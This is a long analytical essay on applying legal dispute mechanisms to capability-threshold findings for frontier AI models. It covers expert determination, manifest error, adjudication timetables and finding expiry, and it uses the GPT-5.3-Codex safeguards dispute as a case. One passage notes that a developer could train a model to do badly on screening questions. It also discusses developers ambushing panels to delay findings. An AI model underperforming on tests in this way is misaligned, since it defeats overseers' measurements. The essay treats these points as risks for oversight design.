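AI tests go out of date within months. If a contract names a particular test and the expert sensibly switches to a harder version, the losing side would have grounds under *Veba* to get the decision set aside. The instructions should therefore let the expert substitute a better method. They should also require a record of the test settings so that both sides can repeat the work.

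### Questions outside the expert's authority

A court makes the final decision on whether an expert has authority over a dispute, whatever the contract provides. The Court of Appeal held this in a case about a hedge fund management firm in which Barclays was a partner. The partnership agreement let an accountant decide disputes about the allocation of profits, and also decide whether a dispute fell within that clause. The court found that the accountant had no authority because the clause applied only after the managing partner had allocated the profits, and he had not done so. Similarly, if an AI contract let the expert review only the developer's own decision about a threshold, the expert would have no authority if the developer never made one.

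Judges have disagreed about whether an expert's decision binds the parties when the expert gets the law wrong. In *Nikko Hotels v MEPC* (1991), Mr Justice Knox held that an expert who answers the right question in the wrong way still binds them. Lord Neuberger doubted in the Barclays case that this was a safe general rule. Suppose a valuer wrongly believes that some shares can't be sold without the board's permission. The parties arguably asked for the value of the shares with the rights they actually carry, and the valuer has not supplied it. The other two judges left the point open.

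Lord Neuberger relied on a distinction between ambiguous and imprecise terms that Lord Justice Hoffmann had drawn in a 1994 telecommunications case. An ambiguous term has a correct meaning, which a court can find, and the parties may have agreed only to a decision based on that meaning. If a term is imprecise, the expert judges whether the facts fit it. "Meaningful" help, in OpenAI's biological threshold, is imprecise, so the expert decides whether it applies. The baseline in Anthropic's AI-research threshold is closer to ambiguous, because the dispute is over which period the policy refers to, and a court might insist on deciding that itself.

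Lord Neuberger also advised that an expert who has to settle a disputed point of law should state what the answer would have been on the other reading. An AI expert could do this with little extra work, for instance by reporting how much a company's progress has sped up against each possible baseline. If a court preferred a different baseline from the expert's, it would then already have the answer.

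### Missing reasons and uncertain answers

If the contract does not require reasons, an expert can give just an answer, which is very hard to challenge because nobody can see how the expert reached it. Halifax Life and Equitable Life required reasons from the expert they asked to set the final price for a transfer of insurance business, for which Equitable had already handed over about £332 million. In the High Court case *Halifax Life Ltd v The Equitable Life Assurance Society* (2007), Halifax argued that the expert's decision did not bind it because he had not explained why he rejected its main points. It added that he had met each side privately, so without an explanation it could not tell what Equitable had told him.

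Mr Justice Cresswell adjourned the case and directed the expert to give further reasons on four points, according to the law firm CMS Cameron McKenna. He thought it would be odd to void an expert's decision because its reasons were thin, when a court would only ask an arbitrator for fuller ones. The same remedy would suit decisions about AI capability, where private meetings are likely because the laboratory's evidence is confidential. Asking for further reasons is also much quicker than testing the model again.

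A certificate also cannot be uncertain or qualified, a rule for which Clyde & Co cite *Shorrock v Meggitt* (1991). AI evaluators qualify their findings heavily, often for good reason. METR judged it "plausible" that Anthropic's July 2026 models had crossed the company's threshold. That was an honest summary of the evidence, but it would probably fail as a determination. A standard of proof in the contract would solve this, because the expert could then turn a 40 per cent chance into a definite yes or no.

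### The London Stadium

Many contracts add an exception for manifest error so that the parties are not bound by a blatant mistake. The dispute over West Ham's stadium tested how blatant the mistake must be.

Under an agreement of 22 March 2013, the football club's parent company could use the stadium for 99 years. E20, the public body that held the stadium, would receive part of the proceeds if the club's owners sold shares at a price that valued the whole club above £125 million. In November 2021, Daniel Křetínský's company, 1890 Holdings, paid the owners £25.8 million for 187 existing shares. It also paid £125 million for 688 new shares and £18 million for an option, never used, to buy another 1,022 shares for £282 million.

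Haynes Boone set out the calculation under the contract's formula, which valued the whole club from the price of the shares sold. The 187 shares sold for £25.8 million, or about £138,000 each, which valued all 3,438 shares at about £475 million. Applying the contract's percentages to that value gave a notional payment of £46.5 million. Because only 187 shares had been sold, E20 was due 187/3,438 of that payment, an undisputed sum of about £2.5 million.

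The option was harder. Its price of £18 million for 1,022 shares, or about £17,600 each, valued the club at only £60.5 million. If the option was a separate deal, that valuation was well below £125 million and E20 would get nothing. E20 wanted to add the two valuations, which gave £535.5 million and raised the notional payment by £12 million. The option covered 1,022 of the 3,438 shares, so E20 claimed that fraction of the increase, about £3.6 million.

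West Ham's parent company pointed out that the contract joined the methods for share sales and options with "or", as alternatives. It also thought that valuing the same club twice and adding the results made no sense. But on 12 February 2023 the expert, Terence Mowschenson KC, sided with E20. He started instead from the definition of the transactions that could trigger a payment, which was broad and mentioned share options. He concluded that the parties had meant to cover a wide range of transactions. In his view, the sale and the option were one transaction, and each method applied to its own part of the deal.

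In January 2025 the High Court judge Paul Mitchell KC found two manifest errors in an expert's determination. Lowery's *WH Holding Ltd v E20 Stadium LLP* (2025) explains that the expert had blended two calculations without any basis in the contract. The expert had also treated the sale and the option as one transaction, although the contract had no way of calculating a single payment for both. RPC's *Manifest error in expert determinations* reports that the judge found the provisions "admirably clear" and thought applying them was a matter of "doing the mathematics".

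The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed him on 23 February 2026. Lord Justice Phillips held that an error is manifest if, after a limited investigation, it is so obvious, and so obviously capable of affecting the result, that there is no room for a difference of opinion. Fenwick Elliott's *WH Holding Ltd v London Stadium LLP (Formerly E20 Stadium LLP)* describes a two-stage test in which the judge asks whether the expert made an error, and then whether it was that obvious. The court rejected E20's proposals that judges skip the first stage and look only for immediately obvious mistakes, and that they do so without hearing argument from both sides.

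Lord Justice Phillips rejected the argument by West Ham's parent company that a formula has only one right answer, so an expert who misreads it must have made a manifest error. The parties had instructed the expert to settle their dispute about the formula without making a manifest error, not to get the formula right. The lower court judge's reading of the formula was strong, and Lord Justice Phillips said he might have adopted it if the choice had been his. But the expert's reading stood because it was arguable.

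A court lets an arguable misreading of the contract stand for the same reason it lets a wrong valuation stand. The two sides disagreed about the contract and chose an expert to settle the disagreement. If a court could substitute its own reading whenever it preferred one, the expert's decision would settle very little. As a result, West Ham's parent company has to pay £3.6 million that it may never have owed.

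A court can still overrule an expert whose decision is irrational. In *Nawaz-Khan v UAP*, decided soon afterwards, the price of a group of companies included certain sums "held" by the business. The expert counted £350,000 set aside in the accounts for possible claims and £158,622 of deferred income, although neither figure represented actual money. The buyer would have paid more because the business had more liabilities. Adams reports in *You wait ages for a decision on manifest error in an expert* that the High Court called this "irrational" and took both sums off the price. The court rejected a separate argument that the expert had exceeded his authority by misreading the formula.

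### Delaware

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and many American businesses choose Delaware law for their contracts. Its courts have drawn on English cases in this area. In *Penton v Informa* (2018), the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, distinguished experts from arbitrators by the authority the contract gives them. An arbitrator can decide whole legal claims, usually after something like a trial, while an expert decides a factual question within a specialist field and normally cannot make binding rulings of law. The words "as an expert and not as an arbitrator" strongly favor treating the decision-maker as an expert. Without them, the court looks at the procedure and how broad the questions are. The Delaware Supreme Court endorsed this approach in *Terrell v Kiromic Biopharma* (2023).

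Whether the decision-maker is labelled an expert or an arbitrator affects how much a court can review. If the decision-maker is an arbitrator, the Federal Arbitration Act usually applies, and a court can set the decision aside only on a short list of grounds, such as fraud, evident partiality or exceeding the arbitrator's powers. A mistake of law is not on the list, and in *Hall Street v Mattel* (2008) the US Supreme Court held that the parties cannot add to the list by contract. The parties have more freedom to choose the grounds if they use an expert.

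Delaware courts defer to experts on facts about as much as English courts do. In *Senior Housing Capital v SHP Senior Housing Fund* (2013), the Court of Chancery refused to second-guess an appraiser whose valuation determined the price of a partner's stake. Delaware courts defer less on what a contract means, unless the parties have clearly left that question to the expert. A Delaware court might well have decided for itself how to read West Ham's formula.

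Delaware courts may also step in before the expert has started. In *Chicago Bridge v Westinghouse* (2017), the buyer of a nuclear construction business wanted an independent auditor to consider claims worth more than $2 billion as part of a routine price adjustment. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the auditor's job was much narrower and blocked the claims. A developer that wanted to delay a finding could similarly argue that part of the threshold raises a legal question. An AI contract under Delaware law should therefore state that the decision-maker acts as an expert and list the terms the expert may interpret.

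### One AI determination with four faults

Suppose a developer and the cloud company that sells its models agree, under English law, to let an expert decide whether a new model gives novices "significant uplift" in a laboratory task related to making a pathogen. They do not define the phrase. They instruct the expert to test the model with web search and a gene-design program and to give reasons. They also agree to accept the answer unless it contains a manifest error. The expert reports that the model has not crossed the threshold, and the cloud company raises four objections.

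The first is that the novices used the model without the gene-design program. Under *Veba*, the finding does not bind the cloud company. The developer cannot make it binding by rerunning the test with the program and getting the same answer, because the companies agreed to accept the expert's result from the specified test.

The cloud company also objects that the expert took "significant uplift" to mean at least a doubling of the novices' success rate. It argues that any statistically reliable improvement should count. Both readings are arguable, so this objection fails, even if a judge would have preferred the company's reading.

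The expert's report contains an arithmetic error. Without the model, 15 of 150 novices (10 per cent) completed the task. Another 150 used the model, and the report lists 12, 11 and 10 successes at three test sites. The expert added these up to 23, a success rate of 15.3 per cent, or about one and a half times the rate without the model. The correct total is 33, or 22 per cent. This is 2.2 times the rate without the model, so the model has crossed the threshold on the expert's own reading. Nobody could defend the sum, and correcting it reverses the answer, so it is a manifest error. If the contract had no exception for manifest error, the cloud company might be bound by the decision. Hanke (2026), in *Manifesting grounds for challenge*, suggests that parties name any particular kind of error they want to catch, and "mathematical error" would be a sensible addition here.

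Few mistakes in AI testing will be this clear. Suppose the expert had added correctly, but 30 more novices had dropped out of the group using the model and none had dropped out of the other group. If the expert counts the dropouts as failures, the success rate is 33 out of 180, or 18.3 per cent, and the model has not crossed the threshold. If the expert excludes them, the rate is 33 out of 150, or 22 per cent, and the model has crossed it. Statisticians can defend either choice, so a court would let the expert's choice stand, even though it matters as much as the addition error.

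Finally, the expert wrote that the developer's safeguards were good enough for release. Neither company had asked about safeguards, so this part is not binding. A court would probably leave the rest of the finding in place, much as the judge in *Nawaz-Khan* removed two items and kept the remaining calculation.

American law would treat some of these faults differently:

| Fault | Expert determination in Delaware | Arbitration under the federal Act |
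|---|---|---|
| Missing gene-design program | Probably not binding, because the expert did not follow the contract | Stands, unless the arbitrator exceeded the powers in the contract |
| Reading of "significant uplift" | A court may decide the meaning itself, unless the contract leaves it to the expert | Stands |
| Wrong total | Depends on the exceptions in the contract | A court can correct an evident miscalculation |
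| Opinion on safeguards | Not binding | A court can remove it |

### When the public bears the cost

Two companies can reasonably agree to narrow review. Either might suffer from a wrong answer, but both save time and money, and they can allow for the risk in the price. West Ham's parent company and E20 ended up with the expert's original answer three years after he gave it, by which time an AI model might be obsolete.

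A mistaken finding that a model is below a biological threshold could harm people who never agreed to accept the expert's mistakes. The reason for the English rule does not apply to them, yet they usually cannot challenge the finding because they are not parties to the contract. The cloud company in the example complained, but a company that earns money from selling the model has a motive to keep quiet about ten missing successes. If the contract lets an independent body ask a court to stop a release, it should also give that body the right to challenge the finding and see the expert's full reasons.

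A right to return to an expert with new evidence would suit AI better than letting a court rehear the whole question. Judges are no better than specialists at deciding how much a model helps a novice, and a developer could use a full appeal to delay an unwelcome finding. The power station's output on the day of its test will never change, but people keep learning what a model can do after its release, as users find better ways of prompting it or connect it to new tools. A finding can therefore become wrong within months without anyone having made a mistake, and none of the traditional grounds of challenge covers this. English law lets the parties add a right to return to the expert. Ashurst's *Manifest Error in Expert Determination* confirms that they can widen or narrow the grounds of challenge as they like. In America, the need to revisit findings is another reason to appoint an expert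 rather than an arbitrator, who generally loses the power to reconsider a case after the final award.

A finding that a model is below the threshold should be easier to reopen than a finding that it has crossed it. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10 per cent chance of passing any single test by luck. If its developer can demand five independent tests, the chance of at least one pass is 41 per cent (1 − 0.9^5). So a developer that wants to overturn a positive finding should have to present new evidence about the model or the test, and the expert should weigh all the results together. For a negative finding, one credible new result from an outside evaluator could be enough. This will sometimes delay a safe model, since repeated testing also produces false alarms, but that seems less harmful than leaving a dangerous one on sale.

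The expert should also have to report any later doubts. A case note on *Veba Oil Supply and Trading Gmbh v Petrotrade Inc* mentions a later dispute, the *Kriti Palm*, in which a testing company certified a cargo of gasoline, then had information that cast doubt on the certificate but did not tell the customer who had paid for it. An AI expert in that position should have to tell both companies and the independent body.

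Reopening a decision cannot undo the release of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone may have kept a copy. It also doesn't help when the expert had all the evidence but misread the threshold, because there is no new evidence to present. West Ham's parent company could not have used this option. For negative findings about severe risks, the contract could let the independent body ask a second group of experts to review the same evidence within a few weeks and replace an answer they thought wrong, even if it was arguable. The developer would lose some speed and certainty, but the decision would stay with specialists.

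## Should a finding bind at once, and for how long?

A second review takes a few weeks, and in the meantime the developer has to know whether it can release the model. Builders have a similar problem when a payment dispute could take years to resolve and they have wages to pay this month. The construction industry solves this with a decision that binds at once but that a court or an arbitrator can later replace. A final expert determination, by contrast, is permanent unless it has one of a few recognised defects.

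### Adjudication and dispute boards

Some British subcontracts used to forbid arbitration until the whole project had ended, so a firm that dug the foundations could wait years before it could start to claim its money. Parliament addressed this in the Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996, which gives each side of a construction contract a right to adjudication, a fast procedure whose decision binds until a court, an arbitrator or an agreement replaces it.

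Section 108 of *Part II Construction contracts* sets the timetable. A party can give notice of a dispute at any time, and the contract must provide a process intended to appoint an adjudicator and refer the dispute within 7 days. The adjudicator then has 28 days to decide. The party that brought the dispute can allow up to 14 more, and any longer extension needs both sides' agreement. Adjudicators must be impartial but can investigate the facts and the law themselves. They can correct clerical slips, and nobody can sue them unless they acted in bad faith. A company cannot avoid these requirements by leaving them out of the contract, because the *Scheme for Construction Contracts (England and Wales) Regulations 1998* then supplies default rules.

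On international construction projects, the contract usually provides for a dispute board, a panel that decides disputes as they arise. The idea goes back to the Eisenhower Tunnel in Colorado, where the state's highways department paid out about $50 million in claims on the first bore. For the second bore, it set up a review board to recommend solutions. *Trends in Dispute Boards and Adjudication* (King, Macedo Moreira and Glover, 2025) quotes an early account of the board, which reported that more than two years had passed without any problems.

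The boards in FIDIC's 2017 contracts make binding decisions. According to McCrea's *The 2017 FIDIC dispute resolution procedure*, a party dissatisfied with the engineer's determination can take the dispute to the board, which has 84 days to decide. Both sides must comply with the decision promptly. Either side can send a notice of dissatisfaction within 28 days, which preserves the right to arbitration but does not suspend the decision. If neither does, the decision becomes final. If a party objects to only part of a decision, the rest becomes final, according to the legal news site Mondaq. After a notice, the two sides have 28 days to try to settle before arbitration can begin. If neither side starts arbitration within 182 days of the notice, the notice lapses.

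FIDIC's 1999 contracts show why enforcement needs its own clause. They required both sides to "promptly give effect" to a board's decision but provided no clear way to enforce this. As the legal database i-law explains, an employer could ignore the decision and use the contractor's need for cash to negotiate a better deal. One dispute over whether an arbitrator could enforce such a decision ran for eight years in Singapore. Under the 2017 contracts, a party can take a failure to comply straight to arbitration, without the settlement period. The termination clause, reprinted in FIDIC's (2022) list of corrections, also mentions a contractor's failure to comply. An AI clause should copy the direct route to arbitration, because no equivalent of the 1996 Act covers AI developers and their obligations would depend on the contract alone.

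### How the courts enforce a temporary decision

In the first English case on adjudication, *Macob Civil Engineering Ltd v. Morrison Construction Ltd* (1999), an adjudicator had ordered Morrison, the main contractor on a shopping development in Wales, to pay a subcontractor about £302,000. Morrison refused, saying the adjudicator had not let it comment on a point about payment dates. Mr Justice Dyson, in the Technology and Construction Court, thought the complaint was hopeless. More importantly, he held that a decision binds even while someone is challenging its validity, because otherwise any loser could keep the money by alleging unfairness. Courts now refuse to enforce some decisions because the procedure was unfair or the adjudicator lacked authority, but such objections rarely succeed.

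Dyson also considered what kind of order a court should make. A company that disobeys an injunction can be in contempt of court, which he thought too harsh for an unpaid bill. He said different considerations apply when an adjudicator tells a party to do something, such as return to the site or open up work for inspection. A finding about an AI model would usually require such action, for example holding back a release or handing over training records, so an injunction would often be the right remedy.

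Courts will enforce an adjudicator's decision even when everyone agrees it is wrong, as the Court of Appeal did in *Bouygues (UK) Ltd v Dahl-Jensen (UK) Ltd* (2000). The adjudicator had to decide whether Bouygues had overpaid or underpaid its mechanical subcontractor. He found that the subcontractor was entitled to £6.98 million after deductions for damages. Bouygues had paid £6.77 million, so he ordered it to pay about £208,000 more. But he had forgotten to subtract the 5 per cent that the contract allowed Bouygues to hold back until later. By Bouygues's calculation that was about £349,000, so the subcontractor owed Bouygues £141,000.

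The adjudicator declined to treat this as a clerical slip, and the Court of Appeal held that his decision was binding. The parties had asked him about overpayment and underpayment, and he had answered that question, although wrongly. An exception for manifest error might have freed Bouygues from the decision, but the adjudication procedure did not include one.

The court still suspended enforcement, so Bouygues did not have to pay straight away. The subcontractor was in liquidation, so the money would have gone to its creditors, and Bouygues would probably have recovered only a fraction after proving the mistake. Judge Peter Coulson later set out the principles for such cases in the Technology and Construction Court's *Wimbledon Construction Company 2000 Ltd. v Vago* (2005). A court may suspend payment if the winner would probably be unable to repay the money. It will not usually do so if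 the winner's finances were just as weak when the parties signed the contract, or if the loser's failure to pay caused the weakness.

Larger sums are treated the same way. Fenwick Elliott's *Carillion Construction Limited -v- Devonport Royal Dockyard Ltd* reports the dockyard company's challenge to an order to pay about £12.4 million. The company objected partly because the adjudicator had used a method neither side had proposed. The Court of Appeal upheld the order, and Lord Justice Chadwick said that the need for the right answer had been "subordinated to the need to have an answer quickly". A party that thinks the adjudicator is wrong should normally pay and then go to court or arbitration.

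### How often parties reopen a decision

British companies use adjudication heavily. *2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom* (Nazzini and Godhe, 2024) reports 2,264 referrals to ten appointing bodies between May 2023 and April 2024, the most on record and 9 per cent more than the year before.

Nazzini and Godhe surveyed practitioners about how often adjudicated disputes went on to court or arbitration. Some 52 per cent said that none of theirs had done so in the past year, and another 18 per cent put the share below 5 per cent. These are shares of respondents rather than of decisions, and most respondents had handled five cases or fewer. The survey also cannot show how many decisions were correct, because a losing party may accept a bad decision when fighting it would cost more than the sum at stake.

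In 219 reported judgments on enforcement since October 2011, courts enforced the adjudicator's decision in full in 77 per cent, in part in 3 per cent and not at all in 20 per cent. Only a small minority of losing parties refuse to pay and then fight to judgment, so the share of all decisions that courts refuse to enforce must be much lower.

However, only 16 per cent of respondents said that adjudications typically finished within the 28-day limit, while 48 per cent said 29 to 42 days and 32 per cent said 43 to 75. Many of these disputes were fairly simple. When asked for the most common types of claim, 63 per cent of respondents chose technical payment claims, in which a builder demands the full sum because the payer missed a deadline for objecting. The median fees suggest that an adjudicator spends between 34 and 47 hours on a case. Testing whether a model helps novices make a pathogen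 would take far longer, so a 28-day limit is realistic for AI only if most of the testing is done before the 28 days begin.

### What nobody can pay back

Courts can enforce doubtful decisions because a later tribunal can order the winner to repay the money. When repayment is unlikely, as in *Bouygues*, they may delay enforcement. The same reasoning suggests that a provisional finding about AI should permit only steps that the developer can later undo.

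Some consequences of a mistaken finding are easy to undo. If a panel wrongly finds that a model has crossed a threshold and corrects itself five weeks later, the developer can then release the model and remove any extra safeguards. It will have lost five weeks of sales and annoyed some customers, but money can largely make up for that.

Some consequences, such as the release of a model's weights, are permanent. Withdrawing a model does not undo an attack already carried out with it. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can stop further use, although users may have kept dangerous instructions. A lost market lead is also hard to restore. If a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a mistaken 84-day delay uses up almost the whole lead, and customers who sign with the rival may never come back.

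The developer should carry most of the risk while a finding is still open to challenge. Unlike the public, it agreed to the clause, and it can plan for delay and shorten the wait by preparing its evidence early. Coulson's principles also support this. A party usually cannot use a risk it could have foreseen when it signed to escape a temporary decision, and a developer that signs an expert determination clause knows that a launch may be delayed.

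There are good objections to putting the risk on developers. A delay can also hurt the public, for example if the model would have helped security teams repair their software. Customers may switch to a competitor that has signed no such clause and has weaker safeguards. A small company with one product might run out of money before the panel corrects a mistaken finding, which is the sort of harm the 1996 Act was meant to spare subcontractors. These are reasons to keep restrictions narrow. The panel could, for example, let vetted customers use the model while it reviews a finding. Developers could also pay into a fund that compensates any of them for sales lost to a delay that later turns out to have been unnecessary, although the fund could not restore a lost lead over competitors.

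A finding that a model has crossed a threshold should bind at once, even if the developer sends a notice of dissatisfaction. A finding that the model has not crossed it should take effect in stages. The developer could first offer the model from its own servers to a limited group of monitored customers, then widen access once the time for challenges had passed. For the most severe risks, it should not publish the weights until a second group of experts had confirmed the finding. When FIDIC's boards order a payment, they can require security so that the money can be repaid if the decision changes, and the closest equivalent for a model is the developer's ability to switch it off.

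FIDIC's partial notices would also be useful, because a body that doubted a panel's biological finding could challenge only that finding and leave the cyber finding in place.

### How quickly a finding goes out of date

METR measures progress by the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days, on a set of mostly software tasks. At that rate, task length grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/110) in *t* days, which is an increase of about 19 per cent during a 28-day adjudication and about 70 per cent during an 84-day board decision.

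| Procedure | Time taken | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudication | 28 days | 1.19 times |
| Adjudication with the 14-day extension | 42 days | 1.3 times |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, August to October 2026 | 78 days | 1.6 times |
| FIDIC board | 84 days | 1.7 times |
| FIDIC engineer, then board | 168 days | 2.9 times |

These figures describe the best models available at each date. A model with fixed weights does not start completing longer tasks when newer models do, although users may find better prompts and tools for it. The trend therefore matters most for a threshold that concerns a developer's overall progress, such as Anthropic's AI-research threshold, and for any finding meant to cover the next model too. Task length is also only one measure of ability, and a model that can complete software tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as helpful to someone making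 a pathogen.

Suppose a contract sets a threshold at tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, about a month of work. A panel's tests put the developer's best model at 40 hours, but the panel cannot rule out 80. If 80 is right, the developer is one doubling away and, with a doubling time of 110 days, could cross the threshold 110 days after the tests. The finding should expire by then. More generally, it should last for 110 × log₂(*T*/*u*) days, where *T* is the threshold and *u* is the highest value the panel considers plausible. If progress speeds up, the 110 must be replaced with the shorter doubling time.

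The time the panel spends deciding counts against those 110 days. If the panel tests the model on the first day and takes 28 days to issue its finding, the finding has 82 days left. If the panel takes 84 days, only 26 are left. A replacement that also takes 84 days would have to start on day 26, almost two months before the panel finished the original. An 84-day procedure can work for a model far below the threshold, but for one close to it, the reviews would overlap constantly.

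These numbers strongly support a standing panel, which FIDIC's 2017 contracts use by default. McCrea mentions a Swiss case in which a contractor tried for more than 18 months to get a board set up. At METR's rate, 18 months is five doublings, a 32-fold increase. A panel appointed before a dispute can also learn how the developer trains and tests its models. If its team had already known Anthropic's records and staff, METR could have spent more of its eleven weeks on the new evidence.

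A standing panel could issue a provisional finding within 28 days and confirm or replace it by day 84. The provisional finding would bind until then, subject to the limits on permanent steps. The expiry date should be counted from the original tests, unless the panel has repeated them, so that confirming an old result does not make it look new.

An expiry date makes less sense for a finding that a model has crossed a threshold, because the model will not become less capable with age. The restrictions should continue until the developer produces new evidence. A finding that a model is below the threshold should lapse on its expiry date, and the precautions should then return unless the panel has renewed the finding. To avoid punishing a developer for the panel's delay, the contract could allow a short extension if the developer supplied everything on time, but only for customers who already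 have the model.

FIDIC's rule that an unchallenged decision becomes final needs changing for the same reason. If nobody objects to a finding within 28 days, it can be final for questions about the past, such as whether the developer broke its contract by releasing a model in March, but it should not settle whether a model released in September is safe. FIDIC's 182-day limit for starting arbitration is also too long, since task length more than triples in that time.

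### Updates to a model

Developers change their models between major releases, and a finding about one version may not hold for the next. More training, more computation per answer, or a new tool such as a gene-design program can push a model across a threshold. But a full review of every minor correction would swamp the panel and discourage developers from fixing faults.

A short screening test could separate minor updates from important ones. The developer would report each update, and one member of the panel would compare the new version's score with that of the last version the whole panel had examined. Comparing it only with the previous version would miss gradual change. Five updates that each raise the score by 10 per cent would together raise it by 61 per cent (1.1^5 = 1.61). Once the total change exceeds an agreed limit, the developer should have to obtain a new finding before releasing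 the update. The panel should keep some of the screening questions secret so that the developer cannot train the model to do badly on them.

The existing finding would still cover the version the panel examined. The developer could therefore keep selling that version during the review, which would make the delay less costly. It could also release an urgent security fix immediately, provided it could reverse the fix and gave the panel access the same day.

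### Speed, accuracy and ambush

Dyson acknowledged in *Macob* that many people would call the adjudication timetable "unreasonably tight, and likely to result in injustice", and Bouygues could reasonably have agreed. The risk of injustice may be greater for AI, because a hurried expert might rely on the developer's own tests or miss an ability that appears only after weeks of careful prompting. A standing panel helps more with the first problem than with the second, because some experiments take time.

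Random error in a test falls roughly with the square root of the number of trials, so extra time improves accuracy slowly. If 28 days of testing give a result accurate to within 30 per cent, three times as much testing would bring that to about 17 per cent (30 ÷ √3). Over the additional eight weeks, the best models' task length would grow by more than 40 per cent. Testing again is therefore usually better than testing for longer when the question is about a developer's current progress. The extra accuracy is worth the wait for a decision to publish the weights of one particular model, because that model is not changing and the developer cannot reverse the decision.

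A fast procedure can also favour whoever starts it. A builder can spend months preparing a claim, give notice just before Christmas and leave the other side a few weeks to answer hundreds of pages. Under the 1996 Act, the adjudicator cannot take the extra 14 days unless the party that brought the claim consents. The courts offer some protection, since a defence of unfair procedure succeeded in 20 of the 219 enforcement judgments that Nazzini and Godhe studied, sometimes alongside a lack of authority. But a company has to resist payment and go to court to use this defence.

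In an AI dispute, the developer is better placed to stage an ambush because it controls the evidence and the launch date. It could send the panel thousands of pages of test results a few days before a release it has already advertised. An outside body with a right to challenge could also file its objections just before a launch, when a delay would do the most damage. Regular disclosure would make both tactics harder. The developer should send the panel results as it produces them, and the 28 days should start only when the panel confirms that it has the model and the essential records. An outside body should have to object within a fixed time of the finding, unless it has new evidence.

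The panel, rather than the party that started the process, should also decide whether to extend the deadline. The existing precautions would stay in force during an extension, so the developer would gain nothing by flooding the panel with documents. The panel might still delay out of excessive caution, so the contract should cap extensions at 14 days. If the evidence is still unclear at the end, the panel should apply the agreed standard of proof and give its answer, with a date for retesting the model.

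## What exactly should the experts be asked, and on what evidence?

A standing panel with firm deadlines can still give a useless answer if its contract contains a bad question, such as "Does this model give significant help to a novice?" To answer that, somebody has to interpret "novice" and choose a comparison group as well as measure the help. Whether the help is "significant" depends on how much extra risk the public should accept, and a biologist has no more authority to decide that than anyone else.

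### Rewriting the novice question

OpenAI's High biological threshold is better because it uses a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021. But it does not define how much help is "meaningful" or how sure OpenAI has to be. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company decides by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

Even the basis for comparison can shift. OpenAI repeats this threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it publishes to comply with Californian and European rules, and adds examples. One example is information that a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet, but it doesn't specify a date. If anyone can now find a model's advice online, the model might therefore meet the definition without matching the example.

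An expert could answer this question instead:

> Does version 4.1 of the model, with its refusals switched off and with web search and the listed design software, at least double the share of novices who finish the listed laboratory tasks within eight weeks, compared with similar novices who have the web but no AI? Answer yes if the probability is above 10 per cent.

Each part of it requires a choice before testing starts:

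| Part of the question | Choice to make | Who should make it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which version, with safeguards on or off | The parties, with technical advice |
| Tools | Which software, and how many attempts | The parties, with technical advice |
| Novices | For example, people with at most two weeks in a laboratory | The parties, with technical advice |
| Tasks | Which harmless tasks stand in for making a pathogen | Biosecurity specialists |
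| Comparison group | The web alone, the tools of 2021 or rival models | A legislature or regulator |
| Size of effect | A ratio, or a number of extra successes | A legislature or regulator |
| Confidence | The probability at which the answer becomes yes | A legislature or regulator |

The last three choices determine how much risk the public bears, so two companies should not settle them alone. Until a law settles them, the companies could adopt figures that an outside body has published after consultation.

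Experts can rank two models differently depending on whether they use the ratio of success rates with and without the model or the count of added successes. A model that raises the success rate from 1 to 2 per cent doubles it but adds only one success per hundred novices, while a model that raises it from 30 to 40 per cent increases it by only a third but adds ten. The count is a better measure of how many extra people could make a pathogen.

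The choice of comparison group can determine the answer. If the control group may use rival companies' models, a new model that merely matches them adds nothing, however dangerous they all are. OpenAI considers rivals' releases separately from its own model's capabilities. Its framework lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. This separation is sensible because a rival's recklessness does not change what OpenAI's own model can do.

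*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) argues that a threshold should be convenient to measure, correspond closely to the threat and be clear enough for experts who see the same results to agree. The authors want people to argue about the definition at the design stage. In their worked example, a decision-maker worries that programmers without security training could attack critical infrastructure. They narrow this to employees who already have access. The question then becomes whether an AI system can write code that spreads through the internal network without standard security software detecting it, and a panel can check whether the software did.

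A precise question can leave out a danger that nobody listed, so the contract could add a reserve question on whether the panel found any other evidence of help at least as great. Answering it would require judgement, but English courts generally leave imprecise terms to the expert.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework links that level to several safeguards, including protection against misalignment (a model working against its developer's intentions) when the company uses the model widely in-house. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI did not appear to have this protection. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a breach could bring fines in the millions of dollars under a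 California law, in force since January, that requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

OpenAI replied that the protection was necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The framework mentions High cyber capability "in conjunction with" such autonomy in the column that describes risks, but the column of safeguards has no such condition. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) and promised to clarify it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that it did not look ambiguous to him.

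Both readings are arguable. The safeguards presumably address the risks in the neighbouring column, which favours OpenAI's reading. But the framework's separate entry for long-range autonomy already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if the model has High capability, so on OpenAI's reading the disputed entry adds little.

The evidence was unclear too. OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitutes and its staff's judgement to conclude that the model lacked this capability. The system card also reports that US government testers saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. But the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in a test by the security company Irregular.

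An independent expert could have decided whether the model had High cyber capability and whether it had long-range autonomy, although the evidence on autonomy was weak. Whether the safeguards depended on one or both of these was a question about what OpenAI had promised, and OpenAI could have settled it before the release by adding one sentence to the framework.

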